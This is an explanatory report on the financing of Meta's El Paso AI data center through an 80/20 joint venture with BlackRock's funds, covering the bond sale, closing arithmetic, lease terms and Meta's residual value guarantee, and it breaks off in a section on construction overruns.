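# The Meta–BlackRock joint venture for a one-gigawatt AI data center in El Paso

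## The El Paso campus and the basics of its financing

Meta Platforms is building a data center campus for artificial intelligence in El Paso, Texas. On July 28, 2026, Meta and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, announced a joint venture to develop and own it. Funds that BlackRock manages take 80% of the venture and Meta keeps 20%. Development will cost about $14 billion. The campus will have one gigawatt of computing capacity, all of which Meta will rent. Meta expects the first of that capacity to come online in 2028. These terms come from the companies' joint press release (Meta, 2026).

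The $14 billion covers the buildings and the long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. It does not cover servers or AI chips, which usually cost more than the buildings in an AI data center. The campus will therefore cost well over $14 billion by the time it runs at full capacity, and Meta will presumably pay the rest.

BlackRock brings two of its units into the deal. Global Infrastructure Partners, which it bought in 2024, invests in assets such as airports, pipelines and power plants. HPS Investment Partners, which it bought in 2025, is a private credit firm that lends directly to companies, outside the banks and the public bond market. Kirkland & Ellis, in *Kirkland Advises BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners and HPS Investment Partners* (2026), lists all three as its clients in the venture. Meta and BlackRock announced the combined 80% stake of the two units'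 funds, but not how the funds split it.

### From groundbreaking to joint venture

Meta broke ground in October 2025 with a $1.5 billion commitment to the site, which it raised to more than $10 billion in March 2026. By May, Blockport's *Meta Secures $13B Financing for El Paso Data Center* had reported that Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan were leading a financing package of about $13 billion, most of it debt, to expand the campus to roughly one gigawatt.

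The deal reported in May differed from the one Meta later signed. Catenaa, another trade site, contrasted El Paso with Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, where the investment firm Blue Owl Capital holds 80% of a $27 billion joint venture. Catenaa reported that in El Paso, Meta would borrow in the ordinary way, own more of the campus directly and carry more of the debt on its own balance sheet. In July, however, El Paso got the same 80/20 split as Louisiana. Either Meta changed its plan in early summer or the May reports described terms still under negotiation. The second explanation is at least as likely, since both outlets are minor.

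The July structure first became public on July 22, when *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BlackRock was leading a $12 billion debt sale and would own 80% of the project. On July 28, Meta and BlackRock put the debt at $12.5 billion. On July 31, Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the two banks, put it at $12.6 billion. The amount was $12.55 billion, which the companies rounded down and Milbank rounded up.

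In its July release, Meta describes the data center as an investment of over $10 billion "from Meta", but its 20% share of the $14 billion in development costs is only $2.8 billion. Meta did not explain the larger figure, which may include servers or may have carried over from March, before BlackRock joined. The $2.8 billion figure is a better guide to how much of the construction Meta is funding.

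Meta and BlackRock expected the deal to close within days of the announcement. In its July 31 notice, Milbank described its work on the bond offering in the past tense but wrote that the BlackRock funds "will own" 80%. BlackRock raised the bond money to help pay for its stake, so the deal very likely closed in August, though the July statements do not confirm it.

Construction was under way well before the financing. The site is in Northeast El Paso, according to *Meta announces strategic venture with BlackRock* (Lopez, 2026), a report for the local broadcaster KVIA. Meta counted over 2,300 workers there in July and expects the number to peak above 4,000. The land and unfinished structures that Meta agreed to transfer to the venture were worth about $2.3 billion, roughly a sixth of the total development cost, which suggests that most of the building still lay ahead. On Meta's schedule, the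 campus is still under construction in late 2026 and at least a year away from running any AI system.

### What one gigawatt means

Developers describe AI data centers by electric power because power, more than floor space, limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is a rate of energy use. A campus drawing one gigawatt continuously would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year, as much as a little over 800,000 average American homes, which each use around 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

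That comparison is rough and could err in either direction. Data centers seldom run at their maximum around the clock, which would lower the figure. But Meta describes the one gigawatt as "compute capacity", which may refer to the computers alone, and cooling would then add to the figure. One trade report gives the campus as 960 MW. The 4% difference may simply be rounding, although the two figures could also measure different things. At one gigawatt, the venture is paying about $14 million per megawatt of capacity, excluding servers.

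### What Meta wants the capacity for

The day after the announcement, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, told stock analysts how he plans to use the company's computing power. The transcript, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), covers Meta's capacity as a whole. The company has said little about El Paso specifically. In the July release, it mentions faster progress on AI models and improvements to the core business.

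A large part of the total goes to training new AI models. Another part supports advertising, which already brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, so this use depends least on new products succeeding. Meta uses language models to choose which posts and ads each person sees. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, credited recent changes to the ad models with 8.3% more ad clicks on Facebook and 15.7% more conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that follow an ad. Both figures are Meta's own measurements.

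Zuckerberg's third use was agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person. More than a million businesses a week were already using Meta's business agents to talk to customers or complete sales. As of July, Meta had not yet released the personal agent. By October 21, Meta was reporting that 10 million people in the United States and Canada were using Muse, its AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

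Meta may also sell computing power to other companies. Zuckerberg said it was receiving many offers well above what it had paid. He did not want to rush to accept them all, because he expected a higher margin from selling AI services than from renting out the machines, and he thought it would be foolish to sell the whole supply for a short-term profit. When the JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth pointed out on the call that Meta was itself buying capacity from outside providers, Zuckerberg answered that demand everywhere far exceeded supply.

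If other companies would pay a premium for Meta's capacity, the El Paso campus might still find a tenant without Meta, which matters to the people financing it. But the mid-2026 offers are weak evidence of this because they were for machines already running during a year of shortage, and El Paso will not open until 2028.

Li similarly said that Meta wants as much capacity as it can get for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, it is putting up buildings and networks now but leaving decisions about servers for later, because usage that far ahead is harder to predict. El Paso is part of this later capacity, so Meta is securing a place to put computers before it knows how many it will need. That helps explain why it wanted a lease it can leave after a few years.

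### Why Meta seeks outside capital

Meta earns large profits, but by the third quarter of 2026 its capital spending on buildings, servers and other equipment exceeded the cash from its operations, so its free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) turned negative. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
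| Operating income | 20.5 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Capital spending | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Much of the fall in operating income came from a $9.89 billion legal charge, which Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes to a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Free cash flow fell because capital spending grew by 80% while cash from operations grew by 9%, from about $30 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $33 billion a year later. These cash figures come from adding capital spending back to free cash flow. In the second quarter, capital spending had already used all but $784 million of the $31.86 billion in cash from operations (Meta, 2026).

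In October Meta raised the low end of its spending forecast for 2026, and *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the new range as $135 billion to $145 billion. Meta spent $72.2 billion in all of 2025. The Straits Times reported that Meta had spent a little over $85 billion by the end of September 2026, so it must spend roughly $50 billion to $60 billion in the final three months of the year to land within its range.

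Even so, Meta could have paid for El Paso itself. On June 30 it held $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities, against $83.7 billion of debt. BlackRock's 80% share of the development costs is $11.2 billion, about an eighth of those holdings. Li's explanation to analysts was as much about the type of funding as the amount. She said Meta has been adding debt to lower its cost of capital and prefers long-term funding for long-lived assets. She named the BlackRock partnership as a further source of such funding.

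Other claims on Meta's cash make that preference easier to understand. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's AI commitments at $454.52 billion. The settlement with the states will cost about $18 billion over a decade, depending on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. In October, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, and Meta plans to appeal. The company intends to create a class of non-voting stock in January 2027, partly to fund investment.

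The El Paso venture relieves Meta of only a small part of its spending. It moves $11.2 billion of construction costs away from Meta over several years, while Meta expects to spend more than ten times that amount in 2026 alone. The arrangement becomes more significant if Meta keeps using it, and El Paso is already the second campus financed this way, after Hyperion.

### Four terms from finance

A special purpose vehicle is a legally separate company that its sponsors create to hold one project and its debt. Suppose two firms set up a company to build a $10 million parking garage. They put in $2 million and the company borrows the other $8 million. If the company cannot repay, the lenders can seize the garage, but they cannot pursue the two firms for the shortfall unless the firms signed a guarantee. The El Paso project has two such companies. The venture, reportedly named Project Sopaipilla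 Holdings, owns the campus. Sopaipilla Investor, which BlackRock controls, owns 80% of the venture and issued the bonds. Quartz (2026) compared the arrangement to Hyperion, where a joint venture also borrowed the money and kept the liabilities off Meta's books.

In a sale and leaseback, an owner sells a property and rents it back from the buyer. A bakery might sell its building for $1 million and lease it back for $80,000 a year. It then has cash for new ovens, but it owes rent and gives up any later rise in the building's value. Meta's arrangement is similar. It transfers its land and unfinished buildings to a company mostly owned by BlackRock's funds, then leases the campus. Unlike the bakery's building, however, most of the campus does not exist yet, and Meta keeps a fifth of it. Meta has also promised to cover part of the loss if the property's value falls too far, a risk the bakery leaves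 entirely to its buyer.

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the price paid. Take a bond that pays $60 a year and repays $1,000 at the end. A buyer who pays $1,000 earns 6%, and one who pays $950 earns more because the payments are the same. The spread is the extra yield over a US Treasury bond of similar length, which investors treat as the safest comparison. If the Treasury bond yields 4.5%, the spread on the 6% bond is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 basis points. On $12.5 billion of debt, each basis point adds $1.25 million a year in interest, and a full percentage point adds $125 million.

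A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay in full and on time. On the most familiar scale, ratings run from AAA down to D, and anything from BBB- upward counts as investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds can hold few bonds rated below that. A company downgraded from BBB- to BB+ may be only slightly more likely to fail, but it loses many of its usual buyers and has to offer the rest a higher yield. A special purpose vehicle has no trading history for an agency to judge, so its rating depends largely on the creditworthiness of whoever pays the rent. Sopaipilla Investor depends on money from the venture to repay its bonds, and the venture will open with a single tenant, Meta.

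## The ownership agreement between Meta and BlackRock

Meta said it chose BlackRock after a highly competitive process but did not name the other candidates. Meta owns its 20% of the venture directly, while BlackRock's funds own their 80% through Sopaipilla Investor, which borrows most of the money it invests.

### From BlackRock's funds to the campus

Sopaipilla Investor, the seller of the bonds, is one level above the venture in the ownership structure. La República's *BlackRock prevé deuda de más de US$12.000 millones para centro de datos* (2026) describes the seller as the holding company for BlackRock's 80% stake. BlackRock's two units are above Sopaipilla Investor. *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (Gambale and Barbuscia, 2026) identifies them as HPS Investment Partners and Global Infrastructure Management, which manages the Global Infrastructure Partners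 funds.

According to Meta and Kirkland & Ellis, funds managed by BlackRock own the El Paso stake. Press reports often name BlackRock or its subsidiaries as the owner, which is less exact. Funds of this kind invest mainly for pension funds, insurers and other institutions, and those clients would probably bear most of the loss if the stake fell in value. The manager earns fees and usually a share of the profits. BlackRock may also have put some of its own money into the funds, but neither it nor Meta has disclosed an amount.

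Stanciuc described BlackRock as the owner, lender and landlord of the campus. "Owner" and "landlord" are fair descriptions, but BlackRock's holding company is the borrower, and the lenders are the investors who buy the notes. Other BlackRock funds could be among those investors. Quartz reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds for Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana campus.

Meta will pay rent to the venture, which will cover its running costs and divide the rest between its two owners. Owners usually split such money in proportion to their stakes. If Meta and Sopaipilla Investor do the same, $80 million of every $100 million distributed will go to Sopaipilla Investor and $20 million will return to Meta. Sopaipilla Investor will pay its bondholders and pass any surplus to BlackRock's funds. For each dollar Sopaipilla Investor owes its bondholders, Meta would therefore have to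 pay $1.25 in rent beyond what covers the venture's running costs, and would get 25 cents of that back.

The bondholders lend to Sopaipilla Investor, so they have no direct claim on the campus. Markets Media Europe's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026) quotes the rating agency S&P Global, which cited the "absence of a direct asset pledge" as its reason for rating the notes slightly below Meta. In a default, the bondholders could not simply seize the campus. Because the notes are secured, however, they could probably take over the 80% stake and would then own the campus together with Meta.

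### What the $14 billion covers, and who buys the servers

The $14 billion budget covers the buildings and long-lived equipment. On a campus like this, such equipment usually includes transformers, backup power systems, chillers and fiber lines, which can last for decades. Servers become outdated within several years, so they are poorly suited to financing that runs until 2048.

Neither company has said who will pay for the servers, but it will almost certainly be Meta, because Meta is the only tenant and the venture's budget excludes servers. In the July call transcript (Meta, 2026), Susan Li treated later chip purchases as Meta's decision. Her remark supports this inference but doesn't confirm it for El Paso, because she was speaking about all of Meta's data centers.

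Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana offers a rough guide to how much the servers will add to the cost. Meta put the cost of expanding Hyperion to five gigawatts at more than $50 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta to build $14B El Paso data center campus with BlackRock* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $250 billion including chips and related items. The difference is about $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the El Paso campus would cost about $54 billion with its servers. Meta would pay about $43 billion of that, for the servers and its share of the construction, and BlackRock's funds would pay about $11 billion, roughly reversing the 80/20 split. This is only an estimate of scale, because chip prices could change a great deal before 2028 and Meta might lease some servers or finance them separately.

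The budget probably excludes the first power plant too. El Paso Electric, the local utility, plans to supply the campus from a 366-megawatt gas plant next to the site and to recover the full cost from Meta, as a customer, through a regulated rate, according to Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026). The "power" infrastructure in the venture's budget is more likely electrical equipment on the campus.

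El Paso's $14 billion budget is higher than those of Meta's other one-gigawatt projects in Ohio, Indiana and Canada, which SiliconANGLE puts at around $10 billion each. SiliconANGLE suggests that El Paso may have a more advanced design, but a simpler explanation is that the budgets cover different things. In March, Meta also described El Paso as a one-gigawatt project costing more than $10 billion, and it is unlikely to have redesigned a campus already under construction between then and July. Rising construction costs could also explain part of the increase.

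### The closing arithmetic

At closing, Meta contributes land and unfinished buildings valued at about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock's funds contribute about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta contributes 32% of the $7.2 billion total but keeps a 20% stake, so it receives a single payment of about $1 billion to bring the contributions into line with the stakes. The table shows the result in billions of dollars, using the companies' rounded figures.

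| | Meta | BlackRock's funds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution at closing | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Payment to Meta | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Left in the venture | 1.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of what is left | 21% | 79% | 100% |
| Share of the full $14 billion | 2.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| Still to pay | 1.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

The shares come out at 21% and 79% because of rounding. If the $2.3 billion and $4.9 billion were exact, a payment of $1.075 billion would produce an exact 20/80 split, and that sum could fairly be described as "approximately $1 billion".

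SiliconANGLE reported the $1 billion as a payment from BlackRock to Meta, in addition to the $4.9 billion. Meta and Kirkland & Ellis both call it a distribution, which normally means money a company pays to its owners, so it most likely comes out of the $4.9 billion. Either way, BlackRock's side supplies the cash, because Meta contributes only property.

The payment in effect reimburses Meta for some of the construction it had already funded. Meta gives up $1.84 billion of assets by moving $2.3 billion of property into a company of which it owns a fifth. It receives about $1.08 billion of that in cash, and the remaining $0.76 billion stays in the venture as Meta's share of the cash for the next stage of construction. Meta neither gains nor loses on the exchange as long as the property is worth $2.3 billion. The valuation matters to both sides because, if BlackRock's contribution is held fixed,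 Meta receives another dollar in cash at closing for each extra dollar of agreed value. The companies have not explained how they arrived at the figure.

After the payment, the venture has about $3.9 billion in cash and $11.7 billion of work ahead of it, assuming the full value of Meta's property counts toward the $14 billion. The owners have committed to cover the other $7.8 billion in proportion to their stakes as construction proceeds, which means about $6.3 billion more from BlackRock's funds and $1.5 billion more from Meta. Meta's remaining share of the building costs is less than 5% of the $31.1 billion it spent on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026.

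### Why BlackRock's side raises more than its share

BlackRock's funds owe $11.2 billion toward construction, but Sopaipilla Investor is raising about $14.1 billion, roughly $2.9 billion more than that. It is borrowing $12.5 billion through the bonds and, according to Markets Media Europe, expects another $1.3 billion in equity and $300 million in interest income.

Meta has committed to pay its own 20%, and it has already contributed property worth most of that amount. The similarity between the $14.1 billion total and the $14 billion cost of the campus therefore appears to be a coincidence, rather than a sign that Sopaipilla Investor is paying for everything.

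The extra money more likely covers the cost of financing. According to the trade site BTW Media, a project may borrow more than its construction cost to cover items such as interest during construction, reserves, fees and contingencies. Interest is the first of these costs because the bondholders expect payments from the start, while the campus is unlikely to bring in rent until its first buildings open in 2028.

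A rough calculation can test this explanation. Gambale and Barbuscia reported that the banks first marketed the notes at about 2.875 percentage points above Treasury bonds. If Treasury bonds yielded a little over 4%, the interest rate would be about 7%, or $875 million a year on $12.5 billion. Lenders to large projects also commonly ask for a reserve of about six months of payments, which would be roughly $440 million in interest. Fees of 1% would add $125 million. The table adds up these costs, in billions of dollars, for two dates when rent might begin to cover the interest.

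| | Rent from January 2028 | Rent from January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest from August 2026 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Six-month reserve | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fees at 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Amount to explain | 2.9 | 2.9 |

These costs account for less than two-thirds of the gap with the earlier date and nearly all of it with the later one. A modest contingency fund would cover what remains in the later case. The later date is more realistic for the whole campus, because Meta expects only to begin bringing capacity online in 2028. The development may also proceed in five phases, according to the City of El Paso, as cited by BTW Media. If so, rent would probably rise in steps as buildings open.

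The $300 million of interest income is also consistent with this. A bond sale raises all the cash at once, while a bank construction loan usually pays out in stages. If Sopaipilla Investor put $4.9 billion of its bond money into the venture at closing, it would have $7.6 billion left to invest until the builders needed it. If that money were spent evenly over two years and the unspent balance earned 4%, the interest would total about $300 million.

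Interest, reserves and fees can therefore plausibly explain the difference, so the $12.5 billion of debt and the $14 billion of construction costs are compatible. This explanation is an inference, because it depends on assumed rates and dates and the companies have not published a breakdown.

### A small layer of equity

Sopaipilla Investor has $12.5 billion of debt and $1.3 billion of equity, so debt makes up about 91% of its capital. The debt equals 112% of the $11.2 billion share of construction costs that it helps pay for. If the owners sold the finished campus for exactly what it cost to build, the proceeds from the 80% stake would not fully repay the original bonds.

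Lenders would not normally accept those terms on a building, but they accept them here because Meta has agreed to lease the campus and cover part of any loss in its value. S&P based its rating on the "substantial level of risk transfer to Meta" during construction and operation. The bondholders rely mainly on Meta's ability to pay and much less on the small amount of equity that ranks below their bonds.

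The leverage also means that Meta will pay more for its 20% of the venture (about $2.8 billion) than BlackRock's funds supply in equity for their 80% (about $1.3 billion). Bondholders provide nearly everything else. Meta may also borrow to pay its share, but it would owe that debt itself.

BlackRock's funds can earn a return on their $1.3 billion in two ways. They keep any rent left after Sopaipilla Investor pays its bondholders, and they will own 80% of the campus free of debt once the notes are repaid in 2048. If the campus were then worth $2.8 billion, a fifth of its original cost, the funds' stake would be worth $2.24 billion, a gain of only about 2.5% a year on money they invested in 2026. They would need substantial surplus rent, an early sale or a higher final value to earn what infrastructure investors usually expect. The companies have not disclosed the rent, so outsiders cannot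 calculate the likely return.

Markets Media Europe is the only source for the equity figure, and it probably took the number from a rating agency's report. Even if the funds put in twice as much equity, debt would still make up 83% of the total. It is also unclear when the funds must pay, which matters because equity protects lenders better if it arrives before the bond money is spent than near the end of construction.

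### Meta's claim to be investing "over $10 billion"

The $10 billion figure Meta used in July, far above its $2.8 billion share of the construction costs, predates the venture. Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026) reported on March 26 that Meta would spend more than $10 billion to develop the site, with one gigawatt of capacity from 2028 and more than 300 permanent jobs. Meta had not yet announced a partner. The July announcement gave much the same cost, capacity, date and number of jobs, which suggests that Meta repeated its March description after BlackRock's funds had taken most of the ownership.

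The servers are another possible explanation, since Meta's total spending at El Paso will very likely exceed $10 billion once it buys them. But at the Louisiana rate, the servers alone would cost around $40 billion, which makes "over $10 billion" a strangely low description. BTW Media warned before the bond sale that Meta's investment figure and the bond total covered different things and that nobody had reconciled them.

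### Meta as builder, manager and tenant

Meta gives up most of the ownership but will provide construction management, property management and administrative services to the venture. It will also be the only occupant at first.

A construction manager typically hires and supervises contractors, tracks the budget and schedule, and checks the finished work. A property manager maintains the site once it opens, and an administrator handles accounts, payments and reports to the owners. Meta has not published what the venture will pay it for these services. The arrangement makes sense because Meta had already started the project and has spent more than 15 years building and running data centers. Replacing Meta halfway through construction would probably cause delays.

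Meta also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from a better building as the tenant and, as construction manager, helps decide how to spend money that comes mostly from the other owner. If the two sides shared every cost in proportion to their stakes, a $100 million improvement to the cooling system would cost Meta $20 million and BlackRock's funds $80 million. Contracts usually limit this problem with an agreed budget, approval rights for the other owner and rules on who pays for overruns. Meta's separate promises to the lenders also give it a reason to control costs.

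An 80% stake would normally let BlackRock's funds outvote Meta, but BTW Media pointed out that ownership percentages do not by themselves show who controls daily operations, purchasing, changes to the construction plans or server installation. Owners settle those matters in shareholder agreements, leases and management contracts. In many joint ventures, the majority owner appoints most of the board, while the minority owner can veto major decisions such as a sale or new debt. The El Paso agreement may follow that pattern, but neither the companies' announcement nor Kirkland & Ellis's summary includes voting terms.

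The form of the bond sale helps explain why so little is public. Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026) describes the notes as a 144A offering, which US rules allow issuers to sell to large institutions without registering it with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Buyers of such bonds normally receive a detailed private document about the issuer and its contracts, so the investors in Sopaipilla Investor probably know much more about control of the campus than the public does.

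The most important missing terms are whether BlackRock's funds can dismiss Meta as manager without Meta's consent and whether they can reject its annual budget. If they can do neither, Meta effectively runs the campus despite its small stake, whereas if they can do both, it acts more like a contractor supervised by the majority owner. These rights also affect whether Meta must include the venture in its own accounts.

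### The advisers

The deal required a large group of advisers. The July announcement lists them by client:

| Client | Adviser | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan | Financial advice |
| Meta | Latham & Watkins | Legal advice |
| Meta | Eversheds Sutherland | Advice on the leases |
| Meta | Arthur D. Little | Commercial due diligence |
| Meta | Arup | Technical and environmental engineering review |
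| Meta | Marsh | Project risk analysis and insurance services |
| BlackRock or its funds | Kirkland & Ellis | Legal advice |
| BlackRock or its funds | Charles River Associates, Turner & Townsend and Marsh | Technical advice |
| The two banks | Milbank | Legal advice |

Besides its corporate and real estate team, Latham & Watkins had lawyers advising Meta on antitrust, energy regulation, finance, employee benefits and intellectual property (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

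Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan advised Meta on the transaction and also ran the bond sale for Sopaipilla Investor, which BlackRock controls. The two jobs overlap because the terms of Meta's lease largely determine how easily the bonds will sell. Banks often combine such roles, but an adviser that also earns fees for selling the bonds has a reason to favor a deal with a large bond sale.

Marsh, an insurance broker and risk adviser, also worked for both owners. The companies have not described its tasks, but a developer's broker usually studies what could damage or delay a project, such as a fire, a hailstorm or the loss of a transformer in transit. It estimates the possible losses and arranges insurance against them. During construction, the policies typically cover physical damage, injuries and sometimes income lost through a late opening. Once the campus operates, the owner needs property and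 business-interruption insurance instead.

An investor's insurance adviser checks whether that protection has high enough limits, which losses it excludes, whether the insurers are financially sound and who receives the money after a claim. BlackRock's funds need that review because a serious fire could interrupt the rent that pays the bondholders. If Marsh did the review for BlackRock, it may have been assessing insurance that it had arranged for Meta. Firms commonly use separate teams to manage such conflicts. Meta and BlackRock disclosed both of Marsh's roles, but not what safeguards applied or whether another firm checked the insurance.

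## Meta's lease and its guarantee of the buildings' value

Meta's rent is the only income the venture can count on. Meta has committed to four years of rent, but the notes that pay for most of the construction run until 2048. To make this gap acceptable to lenders, Meta added a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of any loss in the property's value if Meta leaves early.

### The lease and its exit dates

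Meta will sign several leases with the venture that together cover the entire campus. The leases have a four-year first term and four options to extend, for a possible total of 20 years. An option comes up every four years and Meta's rent starts in 2028, according to 赵's *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, a Chinese press report that draws on the Financial Times and the rating agency S&P Global.

If all the leases begin in late 2028, Meta can leave at the end of 2032, 2036, 2040 or 2044, and the last extension ends in late 2048. The notes mature at about the same time, in November 2048, according to Proximo.

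The buildings are likely to open in stages, and each lease may start when its building opens. If a building opened in 2029, Meta could first leave it in 2033 and could keep leasing it until 2049, after the notes mature. Separate leases might also let Meta give up one building and keep the rest, unless the contracts require it to renew all the leases together. Commercial leases usually require the tenant to give notice of an extension well before the term ends, so Meta's first decision on El Paso could come in 2031.

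### How the guarantee works

The guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion for the whole campus, which falls over time. It covers the first 16 years of the lease term. From Meta's description, a payment would involve four steps:

1. Within those 16 years, an event occurs that meets the conditions of the guarantee.
2. The parties establish the fair value of the property in question.
3. They compare it with the threshold that applies to that property on that date.
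4. If the fair value is lower, Meta pays up to the difference. If it is equal or higher, Meta pays nothing.

The most Meta would pay is the threshold minus the fair value, or zero if the fair value is above the threshold. If the threshold were $10 billion and the fair value $7 billion, Meta would pay up to $3 billion.

Meta did not list the conditions for paying the guarantee in its announcement. At Hyperion, the guarantee applies after Meta declines to renew a lease or terminates one. 赵 reports that the S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin called El Paso almost a copy of that deal, so the same events probably trigger payment here. If property values fell while Meta stayed and paid its rent, it would most likely owe nothing under the guarantee. 赵 also mentions a large penalty for leaving early, which is probably the guarantee itself, since Meta announced no separate exit fee.

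Meta did not publish the schedule for the threshold either. It starts slightly above the $12.55 billion of notes, which suggests that the designers sized it to the debt. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the threshold and the debt might fall together. It assumes that Sopaipilla Investor repays the notes from late 2028 in 20 equal yearly installments at 7.5% interest, like a home mortgage, and that the threshold keeps its initial margin over the debt.

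| Meta leaves at the end of | Notes still unpaid | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| 2036 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 2040 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 2044 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 2048 | 0 | Guarantee has ended |

The table also shows why the window is 16 years. If Meta takes the last extension in 2044, it owes rent until 2048, which can pay off the remaining notes. If it leaves in 2044, the guarantee presumably still applies. So at every exit date, Meta must either keep paying rent or honor its guarantee of the property's value.

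The threshold covers less of the debt than it appears to, because it applies to the whole campus and Sopaipilla Investor owns only 80% of it. At Hyperion, Meta would make any guarantee payment to the joint venture. If El Paso works the same way and the venture divides its money 80/20, a campus worth $13 billion would bring Sopaipilla Investor $10.4 billion, about $2 billion less than it borrowed. The notes will be partly repaid before the first exit, but on the schedule above they would still exceed 80% of the threshold in 2032. The contracts probably close this gap, for example by repaying the bondholders before Meta receives its 20%. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the agencies rated the notes so close to Meta itself.

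### Two hypothetical exits in 2036

Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus at the end of 2036, after eight years, when $9.5 billion of the notes is outstanding and the threshold is $10 billion. The venture immediately sells the empty campus for its fair value, and the contracts put the bondholders ahead of Meta. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Example A: strong demand | Example B: weak demand |
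|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Meta's guarantee payment | 0 | 6.0 |
| Total to divide | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| To the bondholders | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| To BlackRock's funds | 2.5 | 0 |
| To Meta as 20% owner | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Meta's gain or cost on leaving | +3.0 | −5.5 |

In Example A, other companies are short of data centers and pay more for the campus than it cost to build. Meta owes nothing under the guarantee and collects a fifth of the price. BlackRock's funds receive $2.5 billion on about $1.3 billion of equity, plus any surplus rent from the previous eight years. Nobody loses money, although Meta gives up a campus that would be expensive to replace.

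Meta might not leave in such a market. If the lease allows it, the company could extend, fill the buildings with servers, sell the capacity at a premium like the one it reported in July, and keep all the profit.

In Example B, the industry has too many data centers and a buyer pays only $4 billion. Meta pays $6 billion under the guarantee and recovers $500 million of it through its stake. It also loses most of the $2.8 billion it put into the campus. BlackRock's funds lose their equity but keep any surplus rent they have already collected. The bondholders get all their principal back, but 12 years early and probably when safe investments of similar yield are scarce.

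The order of payment matters in Example B. If the venture divided the $10 billion 80/20, Sopaipilla Investor would receive $8 billion and the bondholders would lose $1.5 billion. Meta would receive $2 billion, and its cost of leaving would fall to $4 billion. The order makes no difference in Example A, because 80% of the sale price is enough to repay the notes.

### Why lenders can accept a four-year lease

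Lenders usually want a lease about as long as their loan. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (Clifford Chance, 2026), written by lawyers who worked on the Hyperion financing, explains that rating agencies give little or no value to extensions that the tenant can refuse. A data center lease commonly runs 15 years before any extension, and lenders size the debt to that term. For the Michigan data center leased to Oracle, the rating agency KBRA counted the limited termination rights as a strength and noted that repayment of the notes does not depend on renewals.

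By that standard, El Paso's first term could support only about a third of the debt. On the repayment schedule assumed above, Sopaipilla Investor needs about $1.23 billion a year, and four such payments would repay a loan of about $4.1 billion. The guarantee has to support the remaining two-thirds of the debt.

It can do so because Meta's payment rises by a dollar for every dollar the property's value falls. With a threshold of $10 billion, Meta would pay $2 billion if the campus were worth $8 billion and $9 billion if it were worth $1 billion, so the total is $10 billion either way. The lenders are mainly betting on Meta's ability to pay, whether it signs a long lease or a short one with a guarantee. The long lease commits Meta to 20 years of rent, while the short lease and guarantee commit it to pay either the rent or the loss in value.

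Clifford Chance puts Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana campus, among the deals in which the bond's rating follows the tenant's, and recommends that any right to terminate carry a fee as large as the outstanding debt. Meta's agreement to the guarantee also set off a bidding war among lenders to finance the campus, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

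The protection is still slightly weaker than that of a 20-year lease. Rent is paid on a schedule, while the guarantee pays only if its conditions are met, and the rest of the money has to come from a buyer or a new tenant. Finding one for a gigawatt campus could take a year or more. During that time, the notes would continue to earn roughly $60 million a month in interest on a balance of $9.5 billion.

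An appraisal that is too high could also leave bondholders with a loss. Suppose an appraiser values the campus at $6 billion in Example B, but the best offer is $4 billion. Meta would pay $4 billion, the difference between the threshold and the appraisal. The venture would have $8 billion from the sale and Meta's payment, and even if all of it went to the bondholders, they would lose $1.5 billion. A long lease avoids this problem because the rent can be calculated without valuing the building.

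A collapse in demand for AI could also lower the value of the campus and weaken Meta's finances at the same time, so Meta would owe the most under the guarantee when it was least able to pay. Meta's advertising business makes a default unlikely. A long lease would expose lenders to the same risk, but the guarantee would make the money due in a single payment.

### Construction overruns and the accident exit

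The lease and the guarantee are worth little to lenders if the campus is never finished, so Meta also takes on part of the construction risk. 赵 reports that Meta must pay any costs above 105% of the original budget.

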